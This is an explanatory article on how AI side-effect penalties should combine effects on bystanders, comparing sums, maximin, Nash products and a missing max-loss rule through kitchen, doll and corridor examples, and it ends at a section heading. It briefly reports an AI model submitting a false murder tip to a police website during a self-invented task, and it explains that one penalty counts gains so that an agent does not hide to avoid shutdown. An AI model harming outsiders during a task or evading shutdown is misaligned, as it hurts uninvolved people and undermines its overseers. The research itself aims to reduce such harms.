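# Losses or levels: what an AI side-effect penalty should aggregate across bystanders

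## What is the difference between aggregating losses and aggregating levels?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal that didn't require the change. A side-effect penalty is a number that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward to discourage such changes. If the changes affect several people, the designer has to combine the effects on each of them into that one number. The designer can aggregate losses, meaning how much worse off the agent leaves each person, or levels, meaning how well off each person ends up. The two methods will sometimes lead an agent to opposite actions.

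### Side effects and penalties

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. This is why researchers are interested in a general penalty for side effects.

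In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wrote the agent's total reward at each step as r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the agent has pushed the world away from some reference situation, and β sets how heavily d counts against r. They preferred this to a flat prohibition because some tasks require disruption, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. With a sensible β, the penalty is small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make the omelette, but large enough that it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

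Breaking a vase matters because somebody wanted it whole. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, or harms to outsiders, and note that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it. It is therefore natural to measure the effect on bystanders, the people or other agents who are affected by the agent's actions but did not set its task.

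Current AI incidents involve many bystanders. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to the spam records and never reached the police. If it had, detectives might have lost some hours, and a bereaved family might have suffered much more. Neither had asked for anything, and the harms would have differed in size, as would the circumstances of the people harmed.

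Not every such system has an explicit penalty term. Side-effect penalties come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and researchers have tested them mostly in small simulated worlds. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly considered side effects during evaluation. ToolEmu, for instance, tests an agent by replacing its real tools with a language model that imitates them.

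### Levels, baselines and losses

To avoid harming bystanders, an agent needs a measure of how well off each one is. The usual candidate is a value function, which takes a situation and returns the total reward a person can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) gave value functions of this kind to an agent in a simulated shared kitchen. A cook loses one point for every action, so, leaving discounting aside, the kitchen's value to the next cook is minus the number of steps they still need. In one scenario, the first cook's food contaminates the kitchen with peanut, and the next cook is allergic to it. An agent that judged the next cook's prospects as if they were its own took one step to clean up, and the next cook could not cook. An agent that used the next cook's own value function took two steps to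 disinfect, and the next cook lost nothing.

Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent may harm others if it estimates what they value inaccurately. They also warn that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

Bystander i's level, v_i, is that person's welfare after the agent has acted. Their baseline, b_i, is their welfare in the situation the designer uses to measure the agent's effects. This is often the situation that would have come about if the agent had done nothing, though designers have used others. The person's loss is b_i − v_i, which is positive if the agent has made them worse off and negative if it has made them better off.

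The clipped loss, max(0, b_i − v_i), counts every gain as zero, so the agent earns no credit for doing favours. In another kitchen scenario, where gains did earn credit, the agent took an extra step to switch on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps. This favour was arguably a good thing, but a designer who only wants the agent to leave people alone will not want to reward it. Only some published penalties use clipping.

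### Three rules for combining several people

Economists have several rules for combining many people's welfare into one number. The three that matter most here are easiest to state for levels.

The sum rule adds up the levels, v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n, and picks the action with the highest total, so one point of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. The rule goes back to Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians.

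Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the action that makes the lowest level, min(v_1, …, v_n), as high as possible. The rule is usually called "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. Because only the lowest level counts, actions often tie. The leximin rule breaks these ties by comparing the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The Nash product rule multiplies the levels together, v_1 × v_2 × … × v_n, and selects the action with the highest product. Equal proportional changes count equally, so raising one person from 2 to 4 is worth as much as raising another from 10 to 20. Unlike in a sum, the same absolute gain therefore counts for more when it goes to someone at a lower level, but gains to everyone else still count. The rule only makes sense when all the levels are positive.

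The names of these three rules vary. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026), for instance, calls them utilitarian (the sum), egalitarian (the minimum) and Nash (the product) social welfare. *Optimal Voting* (2026) treats all three as power means. A power mean raises everyone's level to some power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Lowering p gives more weight to whoever has least. With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks actions as the sum does. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum.

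*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) compares two worlds. In the first, half the population has welfare 1 and the other half has 0. In the second, everybody has 0.5. The sum of welfare is the same in both, so the sum rule ranks them equally. The Nash product and the minimum are both zero in the first world and positive in the second, so those two rules rank the second higher. However, a single person at zero makes the product and the minimum zero however well everyone else is doing. Both rules are therefore very sensitive to one person's figure, which is a concern when that figure is an agent's guess.

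The designer can also aggregate losses, in which case a smaller combined figure is better. The sum rule then picks the action with the smallest total loss. The counterpart of maximin is the max-loss rule, which picks the action whose largest individual loss is smallest. The Nash product is harder to adapt to losses.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, will use a kitchen after a robot finishes working there. If the robot does nothing, Ana's welfare will be 10 and Ben's will be 3, on a scale that means the same for both. Those are their baselines. Besides doing nothing (D), the robot has four options.

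| Option | Ana's level | Ben's level | Ana's clipped loss | Ben's clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (do nothing) | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Option C is the only one in which anybody gains. Ben goes from 3 to 4, so his loss is −1 and his clipped loss is 0.

Suppose the task forces the robot to choose between A and B, which earn the same task reward. A lowers only Ana's level, by 3, and B lowers only Ben's, by 1. Maximin on levels selects A, because the lowest level is 3 under A and 2 under B. The max-loss rule selects B, because the largest loss is 3 under A and 1 under B.

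(If the task rewards differ, β comes into it. Say A finishes the job sooner and earns one extra point. A's max-loss penalty is larger than B's by 2β, so an agent with that penalty takes A only when β is below 0.5.)

A designer who gets one of these answers has chosen both a rule and the quantities it aggregates. The second choice is easy to make without noticing, partly because "worst-off" can refer to levels or losses. Ben has the lower level in both A and B, so in terms of levels he is the worst-off whatever the robot does, but Ana loses the most from A. Somebody who sets out to "protect the worst-off" could therefore write down either rule and believe it does so.

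The formulas do little to distinguish losses from levels either. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda et al., 2025), which studies systems such as road traffic and water supply, defines the Rawlsian rule for costs as making the highest individual cost as low as possible, and describes it, as is usual, as a concern for the worst-off. Whether the rule protects the worst-off depends on what the engineer enters as a cost. If the cost is each driver's total travel time, the rule protects whoever has the longest journey. If the cost is the delay that a diversion adds, the same rule protects whoever is delayed most, who may live five minutes from work.

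The choice of input also determines which measurements the designer has to get right. Shilov and colleagues distinguish being able to compare people's levels from being able to compare changes in them, and either is possible without the other. Suppose the robot's scale for Ben has its zero in the wrong place, and all his levels should be 10 higher. Correcting this leaves his losses unchanged, so the max-loss rule still picks B. But Ana's and Ben's levels are now 7 and 13 under A, and 10 and 12 under B. Ana is now the worse off under both options, so maximin switches from A to B.

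This worry applies to value functions. In the simulated kitchen, where a cook loses a point for each step, a cook with a long recipe has a lower value than a cook making toast, but that doesn't mean the first cook is deprived. The extra steps the agent causes each cook are much easier to compare than their values.

A rule that compares losses also requires the robot to get the spacing between welfare levels right. Suppose the robot has everyone in the right order, but the true welfare figures are the logarithms of the ones in the table. The lowest level is still higher under A, so maximin still chooses A. But Ana's loss under A shrinks to about 0.36, while Ben's under B is about 0.41, so the max-loss rule switches from B to A. The switch happens because a point in the table is worth more near the bottom of the true scale than near the top.

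Unlike levels, losses also need a baseline. Shilov and colleagues take it as a standard axiom that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on anyone's costs in a third. The max-loss rule breaks that axiom because every comparison uses the baseline, which is a third outcome. If Ana would have been at 7 even without the robot, then A costs nobody anything and B still costs Ben 1. The max-loss rule now picks A, although neither A nor B has changed.

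## Which of the two do existing side-effect penalties use?

Researchers have used both. Early penalties mostly added up losses, though in what the agent itself could do. When researchers began to count effects on other people, they also tried levels. They have combined levels, but not losses, with rules that favour the worst-off.

### Penalties on the agent's own abilities

The relative reachability penalty, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, measures how easily the agent could bring about each possible state of the world. A state's reachability is 1 if the world is already in it, and falls towards 0 the more steps the agent would need. For each state, the penalty subtracts the current reachability from the reachability in the baseline situation, counting any increase as zero. It then averages over all the states. This is a clipped loss under the sum rule, with states in place of bystanders.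 Smashing a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and smashing a second vase makes more states unreachable. An older kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to its starting state, so it was the same for one smashed vase as for a hundred.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the states with a set of randomly generated goals. Its penalty, attainable utility preservation, compares how much reward the agent could collect on each goal after acting with how much it could collect after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory improves its prospects on almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage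 it. That is a good reason to limit an agent's own power, but not to penalize the agent when a bystander becomes better off.

In option C in Ana and Ben's kitchen, Ana loses 6 and Ben gains 1, so the total depends on how gains are counted. It is 6 if Ben's gain is clipped to zero, 5 if the gain is credited against Ana's loss, and 7 if it counts as a further disturbance.

Krakovna and colleagues put relative reachability and attainable utility into one general form, the weighted sum Σ w_x · f(b_x − v_x), where x runs over the states or goals, w_x is a weight, and f determines how gains are treated. A designer could approximate the max-loss rule by making f grow steeply, for example by raising clipped losses to a high power, but neither published version does this.

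*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) moves from levels to losses. Its first version of the future-task reward rewards the agent for how well it could do on tasks it might get later, which is a weighted sum of levels. This led an agent to take sushi away from a diner, so the second version adds a baseline. In a deterministic world, it credits the agent on each task with the smaller of what it can achieve now and what it could have achieved after following a default policy, such as doing nothing. This creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

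### Penalties on effects on other people

An agent can keep all its own options open and still ruin somebody else's, as in the example of the cook with the peanut allergy. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) therefore counts other agents' goals. It scores a plan by adding up the weights of all the goals that other agents could have reached at the start but can't reach once the plan is complete. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. Driving straight to the factory blocks all three goals and scores 3, while cleaning up some of the oil on the way blocks only the wood and scores 1.

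The list contains only goals that were reachable at the start, so making a new goal reachable doesn't change the score. The score is a sum of clipped losses, so it doesn't depend on which bystander loses a goal. A plan that blocked the raccoon's only goal but left both of the beaver's reachable would also score 1.

In 2022, Alamdari and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, with formulas for both levels and losses. In their set-up the agent works alone until it finishes, and then other people use the same space, following fixed habits. At each step before the end, the agent receives α₁·r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary task reward. On the step that finishes the job it receives

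α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·F

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards and F measures how good the final state is for the others. The two α's are "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero the agent is oblivious to everybody else, and with α₁ at zero it ignores its own reward. So α₂ does roughly the job that β does in a penalty, except that the agent tries to make F large.

To calculate F, the agent needs a list of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. Writing s₀ for the initial state and s′ for the final one, Alamdari and colleagues considered three formulas:

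- Expected value (their Equation 2): Σ P(V)·V(s′)
- Worst case (Equation 3): the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero
- Negative change (Equation 4): Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The expected-value and worst-case formulas use levels, since both refer only to the final situation. If each V belongs to a different bystander and all are equally probable, the expected-value formula gives the average level, which ranks actions as the sum rule does, and the worst-case formula is maximin.

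However, the value functions on the list could all be guesses about what one person wants. The worst-case formula would then make the agent cautious about what it doesn't know, which is unrelated to fairness between people. A 2021 preprint of the same work by Alamdari and colleagues has a separate formula for people. For each person, it averages over the guesses and multiplies the result by that person's caring coefficient. It then takes the lowest figure across people.

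This multiplication can make the robot protect a person less when it cares about them more. Suppose the robot cares four times as much about Ben as about Ana. Option A gives Ana a level of 7 and Ben a level of 3, which become 7 and 12 after multiplication. Option B gives them 10 and 2, which become 10 and 8. The lowest figure is now higher under B, so the robot picks B, even though Ben is worse off there. If it had cared about them equally, it would have picked A. This happens because a large coefficient raises a positive level, so the person seems better off than they are. In the paper's experiments people lose a point per step, so their levels are mostly negative, and a larger coefficient does give a person more protection.

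### Why the negative-change formula is a clipped loss

The negative-change formula contains no subtraction, so it may not look like a loss. But take any one value function. If that person ends up worse off than at the start, the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀) is V(s′), which equals V(s₀) minus the loss. If they end up no worse off, the smaller figure is V(s₀) and the clipped loss is zero. In both cases

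min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′))

and averaging over the value functions gives

Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = Σ P(V)·V(s₀) − Σ P(V)·max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′))

The first term on the right depends only on the initial state, so the agent can't affect it. The second term is the expected clipped loss, with the initial state as the baseline. An agent that maximises the left-hand side therefore minimises this loss.

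The agent receives F only when it finishes, so it may put off finishing if F is negative. Alamdari and colleagues proved, for the expected-value formula, that the agent will still finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and finishing is possible. A designer could also drop the constant and subtract the expected clipped loss directly. An agent that had harmed nobody would then have an F of zero and no reason to delay.

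The formula compares only the start with the finish, so, as the 2021 preprint points out, an agent could do some harm and then just enough good to offset it. If each value function belongs to one person, the agent has to compensate the person it harmed, because the formula clips each person's change before adding. If a single V combines several people, which Alamdari and colleagues allow, one person's gain can offset another's loss. Under option C, the robot would face a loss of 5 if the formula added before clipping, and 6 if it clipped before adding.

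### Where each formula leaves the doll

Alamdari and colleagues illustrated the difference between the formulas with an example involving a doll. Six agents enter a small grid world one at a time, each from their own entrance. Each wants to play with the doll and leave the way they came in, and loses a point for every step. The learning agent goes first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and treats all six agents' value functions as equally probable.

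With no concern for others, the learning agent walked off with the doll. With the expected-value formula, its best policy was to leave the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents. With the worst-case formula, its best policy was to put the doll where the furthest agent's walk would be as short as possible. With the negative-change formula, its best policy was to leave the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for agent 6. In another version, modelled on the future-task reward, the agent considered only its own future and left the doll at its own entrance.

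Suppose, in a one-dimensional version, that three people will enter a corridor through doors at squares 0, 2 and 10, and the doll is at square 8. Each person's level is minus the number of steps from their door to the doll. A robot is passing along the whole corridor anyway, so it can drop the doll on any square with no extra effort.

| Doll left at square | Levels of the people at 0, 2 and 10 | Total level | Lowest level | Total clipped loss | Largest clipped loss |
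|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2, 0, −8 | −10 | −8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | −5, −3, −5 | −13 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 (not moved) | −8, −6, −2 | −16 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −10, −8, 0 | −18 | −10 | 4 | 2 |

The expected-value formula puts the doll at square 2, because moving it one square either way from there would help one person and hurt two. The worst-case formula puts it at 5, halfway between the two outermost doors. The negative-change formula leaves it at 8, because any move to the left lengthens the walk from door 10 and any move to the right lengthens the other two.

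At square 2, the people at doors 0 and 2 each save six steps, and the person at door 10 walks six more. The expected-value formula counts this as a net saving of six steps, while the negative-change formula counts only the six extra steps.

### When gains earn credit

A scenario called Cookies, in which the agent switched on the oven for the next cook, shows the same effect with only one bystander. Alamdari and colleagues used the expected-value formula with both caring coefficients at 1, so the agent scored one point more by helping. Ignoring discounting, it would have helped at any α₂ above one half. The negative-change formula would have given it no reward for helping, because the next cook's level was already at its initial value and the formula caps it there.

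In a larger experiment, agents gathered materials and built boxes in a factory that only one key could open. With α₂ at zero, the first agent left without returning the key, and the second could not build anything. With α₂ slightly above zero, the first agent returned the key before leaving, at little or no loss to itself. At higher values, it started carrying materials to the factory for its successor. This took a lot of effort for a small benefit, and the average reward of the two agents fell. A rule based on clipped losses would have given the first agent no reason to do more than return the key.

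In one of the paper's examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. When the learning agent gave the owner a caring coefficient of 1, it walked around the garden. When the coefficient was 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced the third agent to take the long way round. The fence was worth building by that weighting, because ten times 20 is more than 50. If the third agent would otherwise have crossed the garden, the fence leaves the owner better off and the third agent worse off than if the learning agent had done nothing. A clipped-loss penalty would then count the third agent's detour but not the owner's gain.

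### Extensions since 2022

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, restated all three formulas, now with the aim of maximising everyone's collective welfare. They also suggested generalised Gini weights, which give a larger caring coefficient to people with lower expected returns. Equal weights produce the sum rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest level produces maximin. In the choice between A and B, if the person at the lower level has weight w and the other has weight 1, A scores 3w + 7 and B scores 2w + 10. The robot therefore switches from B to A once w exceeds 3. These weights offer a useful compromise between the sum rule and maximin, but they work entirely with levels.

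Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, treated property and people differently. Their scenario comes from a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent is penalized for losses to the environment compared with doing nothing, with any gains clipped to zero. For the other person, the full change compared with doing nothing is added to the agent's reward, so gains count too. In a layout where the trapped person was away from the agent's route, the agent never made the rescue with only the environmental penalty, but did so in over 99% of episodes with both terms. In a basic layout with nobody trapped, the agent with both terms left over 99% of the vats whole. The term for the person also uses a baseline, so a baseline doesn't stop an agent from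 helping unless the designer also clips the gains.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured harm as a loss but tried to reduce it with a sum of levels. They studied assistants that serve one user while a bystander shares the space. They measured welfare as empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens next. A bystander's loss is their empowerment when the assistant moves at random minus their empowerment with the trained assistant, without clipping. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, between 27% and 96% of the randomly generated layouts showed a loss. The highest figure came from an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

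As a first remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user's reward fell. This objective has no baseline or clipping, so it still allows the kind of harm they set out to measure. For example, an action that gives the user three units of empowerment and takes two from the bystander raises the total.

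Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also used levels, but with a strong preference for those who have least. Their robot has no other task, so this is a complete objective and not a penalty. They measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits, and someone with four such goals has 2. The robot tries to increase

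P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where I is each person's power and a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. Take two people with 3 bits each, and set ξ to 1. The sum is ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼, so P is 2. If one of them falls to 2 bits, that person alone contributes ¼, and the other still contributes something, so P is below 2 however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham wanted this property, and they made it one of their axioms that some reductions in one person's power should be impossible to make up for by empowering someone equally powerful.

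This depends on where people end up, though it can look like protection against large losses. If we read Ana's and Ben's welfare as bits of power, P is about 2.9 under option A and 2.0 under B. The robot therefore picks A, as maximin would, and Ana loses 3 bits.

### The missing formula

The table sorts these proposals by the rule they use and the quantity they apply it to.

| Rule | Levels | Clipped losses | Changes, with gains counted |
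|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Expected value (2022); first future-task reward; user's plus bystander's empowerment | Relative reachability; future-task reward with a baseline; blocked goals in planning; negative change (2022) | Attainable utility preservation (gains count against the agent); the vat-smashing agent's term for the other person (gains count in its favour) |
| Extra weight for the worst-off | Generalised Gini weights (2024); Heitzig and Potham's objective | None | None |
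| Only the worst-off counts | Worst case (2022) | None | None |

Alamdari and colleagues used the worst case only with levels and the baseline only with a sum, and the later proposals left the same gap. The max-loss rule belongs in the bottom row, under clipped losses. In their notation, with V_ij as the j-th guess about person i's value function, that person's expected clipped loss is

L_i(s′) = Σ_j P(V_ij)·max(0, V_ij(s₀) − V_ij(s′))

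and the missing formula is

F(s′) = −max_i L_i(s′)

The result also depends on whether the penalty clips before or after averaging over possible outcomes. If the robot assigns equal probability to Ben gaining 4 and losing 4, clipping first gives an expected loss of 2, while averaging first gives zero.

Combining the two existing formulas, by taking the worst case of min(V(s′), V(s₀)) across people, does not give the max-loss rule. The baselines separate out into a constant in a sum, but not inside a minimum. The lowest of everyone's final and initial levels is the lowest final level, capped at the lowest initial one. For Ana and Ben it is 3 under A and 2 under B, so the robot picks A, as it would under maximin on levels, whereas the max-loss rule picks B. To get the max-loss rule, the designer has to subtract each person's baseline before comparing people.

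The max-loss rule and the negative-change formula agree when the robot is free to leave the doll alone, because then nobody loses anything. Suppose instead that the robot has to clear squares 6 to 9. The best remaining places are 5 and 10. At 5, one person walks three steps further than before. At 10, two people each walk two steps further. The negative-change formula selects 5, because the total loss is 3 there and 4 at square 10. The max-loss rule selects 10, because nobody loses more than 2. Squaring the losses before adding them is already enough to select 10, since the totals are then 9 at square 5 and 8 at square 10. The max-loss rule leaves the doll at the door of the person who started with the shortest walk, while the person at door 0, who started with the longest, now has to walk ten steps.

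## When do losses and levels rank actions the same way?

Under the sum rule, losses and levels rank actions the same way, provided the baseline is fixed and gains count in full. The same is true of the Nash product if the designer measures the fraction of baseline welfare each person keeps. Maximin and the max-loss rule agree only in special cases, such as when everyone starts equally well off.

### Adding up losses

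The total loss across all bystanders splits into two parts:

Σ(b_i − v_i) = Σb_i − Σv_i

If the baselines are fixed, their sum Σb_i doesn't depend on what the agent does. The total loss is then that sum minus the total level, so the action with the smallest total loss also has the highest total level. In Ana and Ben's kitchen, the sum is 10 + 3 = 13. The total levels for D, B, E, A and C are 13, 12, 11, 10 and 8, and the total losses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

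Losses and levels give the same ranking of actions and the same differences in score between them. Each point taken off the total level adds exactly one point to the total loss, so subtracting β times the total loss has the same effect on the robot's choices as adding β times the total level. The one exception is timing, because the two versions differ by 13β, and an agent that receives this term only when it finishes might finish sooner or later depending on which version is used.

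d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe the sum rule in a way that makes the agreement obvious. One outcome is at least as good as another if the people who gain from the move gain at least as much in total as the losers lose. Described like this, the rule doesn't use levels at all.

The baselines still separate out into a constant if the designer gives people different weights, say 3 for Ben and 1 for Ana, as long as each person's weight is the same under every action. Generalised Gini weights depend on who ends up lowest, so a person's weight can change from one action to another, and the baselines no longer separate out into a constant.

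Maximin and the max-loss rule agree when everyone has the same baseline b, because the largest loss is then b minus the lowest level. Ana and Ben have different baselines, 10 and 3, so whoever loses the most may not end up with the lowest level.

### What clipping changes

Suppose the robot has another option, F, which leaves Ana at 14 and Ben at 1.

| Option | Levels (Ana, Ben) | Total level | Total unclipped loss | Total gain | Total clipped loss |
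|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 14, 1 | 15 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 10, 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10, 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 9, 2 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 7, 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

F has the highest total level, but its total clipped loss is 2, which is worse than doing nothing. Clipping removes the gains that would have offset the losses, so the total clipped loss equals the total unclipped loss plus the total gain.

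Clipping can't change the order of two actions that produce the same total gain. It puts the action with the higher total level behind only when that action's extra gains are larger than its lead. F leads D by 2 and B by 3, and produces 4 more points of gain than either, so clipping puts it behind both. F leads E by exactly 4, so clipping makes them tie. F leads A by 5 and stays ahead.

Losses and levels rank actions the same way if nobody can gain from anything the agent does, because there are then no gains to clip. Salad, a kitchen scenario from Alamdari and colleagues, comes close to this. The agent cooks first, taking ingredients from the fridge. If it ignores the next cook, it leaves the fridge open, which ruins the remaining ingredients. As long as the agent cannot make the next cook better off than at the start, the expected-value and negative-change formulas both favour closing the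 fridge.

Clipping is meant to discourage actions like option F, in which the robot takes 2 points from Ben to give Ana 4. When the baseline is the outcome of the robot doing nothing, doing nothing always has a clipped loss of zero, so a clipped-loss penalty never favours harming one person to benefit another over leaving both alone. A designer who wants the robot to make good trades on other people's behalf will see this as a defect.

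The agreement also fails if the baseline changes with the agent's earlier actions, because Σb_i is then no longer constant. Krakovna and colleagues used a default policy as the baseline, which makes the result depend on when the default begins. Suppose the robot's earlier steps have already lowered Ana's baseline to 6, and its route leaves her at 6 and Ben at 3. The route then has a lower measured loss than option B (0 compared with 1), but also a lower total level (9 compared with 12).

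### Multiplying what people keep

Ana keeps 7/10 of her welfare under option A, and Ben keeps 2/3 of his under option B. If we multiply these retained fractions across people, the baselines separate out again:

Π(v_i / b_i) = Πv_i / Πb_i

The denominator is fixed, so the product of the retained fractions ranks actions the same way as the Nash product of levels. For D, A, B, E, C and F, the products of levels are 30, 21, 20, 18, 16 and 14. Dividing by 30 gives about 1, 0.70, 0.67, 0.60, 0.53 and 0.47. Unlike the sum, the Nash product ranks A above B, because A removes 30% of Ana's welfare and B removes a third of Ben's.

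This works because the Nash product's ranking doesn't depend on the units in which each person's welfare is measured. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that multiplying one person's figures by a constant never changes the ranking, so only the ratios between that person's own figures matter. Dividing by a baseline is one such multiplication. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a game theory example using the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. Rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if social welfare is a sum, but not if it is a Nash product.

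The lecture notes also suggest that when people started from very different levels, it may make more sense to compare their relative gains or losses than their final levels. Making this switch doesn't change the ranking under the Nash product, but it can under the sum rule. The retained fractions add up to 1.70 for A and 1.67 for B, so a robot that sums them would pick A, whereas one that sums levels would pick B.

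The result for products is really the result for sums again, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

Σ log(v_i / b_i) = Σ log v_i − Σ log b_i

The product rankings can also differ if the designer caps every fraction at 1 so that gains earn nothing. An action that left Ana at 8 and Ben at 4 would then score 0.8 and rank below doing nothing, although its product of levels is 32. Agreement requires all the figures to be positive, because a baseline of zero leaves the fraction undefined and a single negative baseline reverses the ranking. Multiplying the losses b_i − v_i themselves doesn't give a usable rule.

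### Why the sum is the only rule that always agrees

Subtracting 10 from all of Ana's levels and 3 from all of Ben's only moves the zero on each person's scale. A rule therefore ranks actions the same way with levels as with unclipped losses for every possible baseline only if moving people's zeros by different amounts never changes its ranking.

This is a demanding condition. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that it leads to the sum rule. They considered rules that can rank any set of three or more outcomes consistently, whatever people's welfare figures are, and showed that the sum is the only one that meets four conditions:

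- **Independence:** the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two outcomes.
- **Strong Pareto:** if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the outcome is better.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging people's names makes no difference.
- **Invariance to individual origins:** the ranking stays the same if we add a different constant to each person's figures, or multiply everybody's figures by the same positive number.

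The proof, adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, is short for two people. If two outcomes have the same total and Ana is better off by t in the first, Ben must be better off by t in the second. We can move Ana's zero to the lower of her two levels, and Ben's to the lower of his, without changing the ranking. The first outcome becomes (t, 0) and the second becomes (0, t). These differ only in who has which level, so by anonymity they tie. Any two outcomes with the same total must therefore be equally good.

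If two options have different totals, the one with the larger total ranks higher. Suppose option A gives Ana 7 and Ben 3, written (7, 3), for a total of 10, and option B gives (10, 2), for a total of 12. Taking one point from each person under B leaves (9, 1), which has the same total as A. If we move Ana's zero to 7 and Ben's to 1, (9, 1) becomes (2, 0) and A becomes (0, 2). These differ only in who gets the 2, so (9, 1) and A tie. Both people are better off under B than at (9, 1), so B must be better than A.

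With more people, we can put each list in increasing order, subtract the smaller figure in each position from both lists, and repeat. For example, (0, 0, 6) and (1, 2, 3) have the same total. Subtracting 0, 0 and 3 leaves (0, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 0). We then reorder the second list as (0, 1, 2) and subtract 0, 0 and 2, which leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). These lists contain the same figures in a different order, so the original lists tie.

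Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, showed that the theorem doesn't need the common rescaling. If the ranking depends only on the welfare figures, it is enough to assume anonymity, invariance to separate shifts, and that an outcome is better if everybody is better off.

This is an argument for using the sum only for someone who already accepts that the zeros don't matter. Reducing the choice to (2, 0) against (0, 2) hides the fact that Ben is at 1 or 3 while Ana is at 9 or 7. Someone who thinks Ben's low level should count will object to moving the zeros. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept this point, writing that the sum rule's insensitivity to how welfare is distributed is built into the invariance condition.

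Blackorby and colleagues also derived the sum without any assumption about measurement. They replaced anonymity and invariance with "incremental equity", which requires a gain or loss of a given size to count equally whoever receives it. This makes the moral judgement more explicit, but it is very close to assuming the conclusion. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers remark that the force of the condition is not self-evident.

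The theorem doesn't rule out the max-loss rule, which also ranks actions the same way when a person's level and baseline shift by the same amount. But the rule fails the independence condition because of its baseline. A designer who wants to compare losses without adding them up has to give up independence.

The 2002 survey has two related results. If we drop anonymity but require that small changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking, strong Pareto and separate shifts lead to a weighted sum, with a fixed positive weight for each person. If we replace separate shifts with separate rescalings, and all the figures are positive, they lead to a weighted Nash product. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal in both cases. So among rules that meet these conditions, only the sum always ranks actions the same way by levels and by losses, and only the Nash product always does so by levels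 and by retained fractions.

### What each rule has to compare between people

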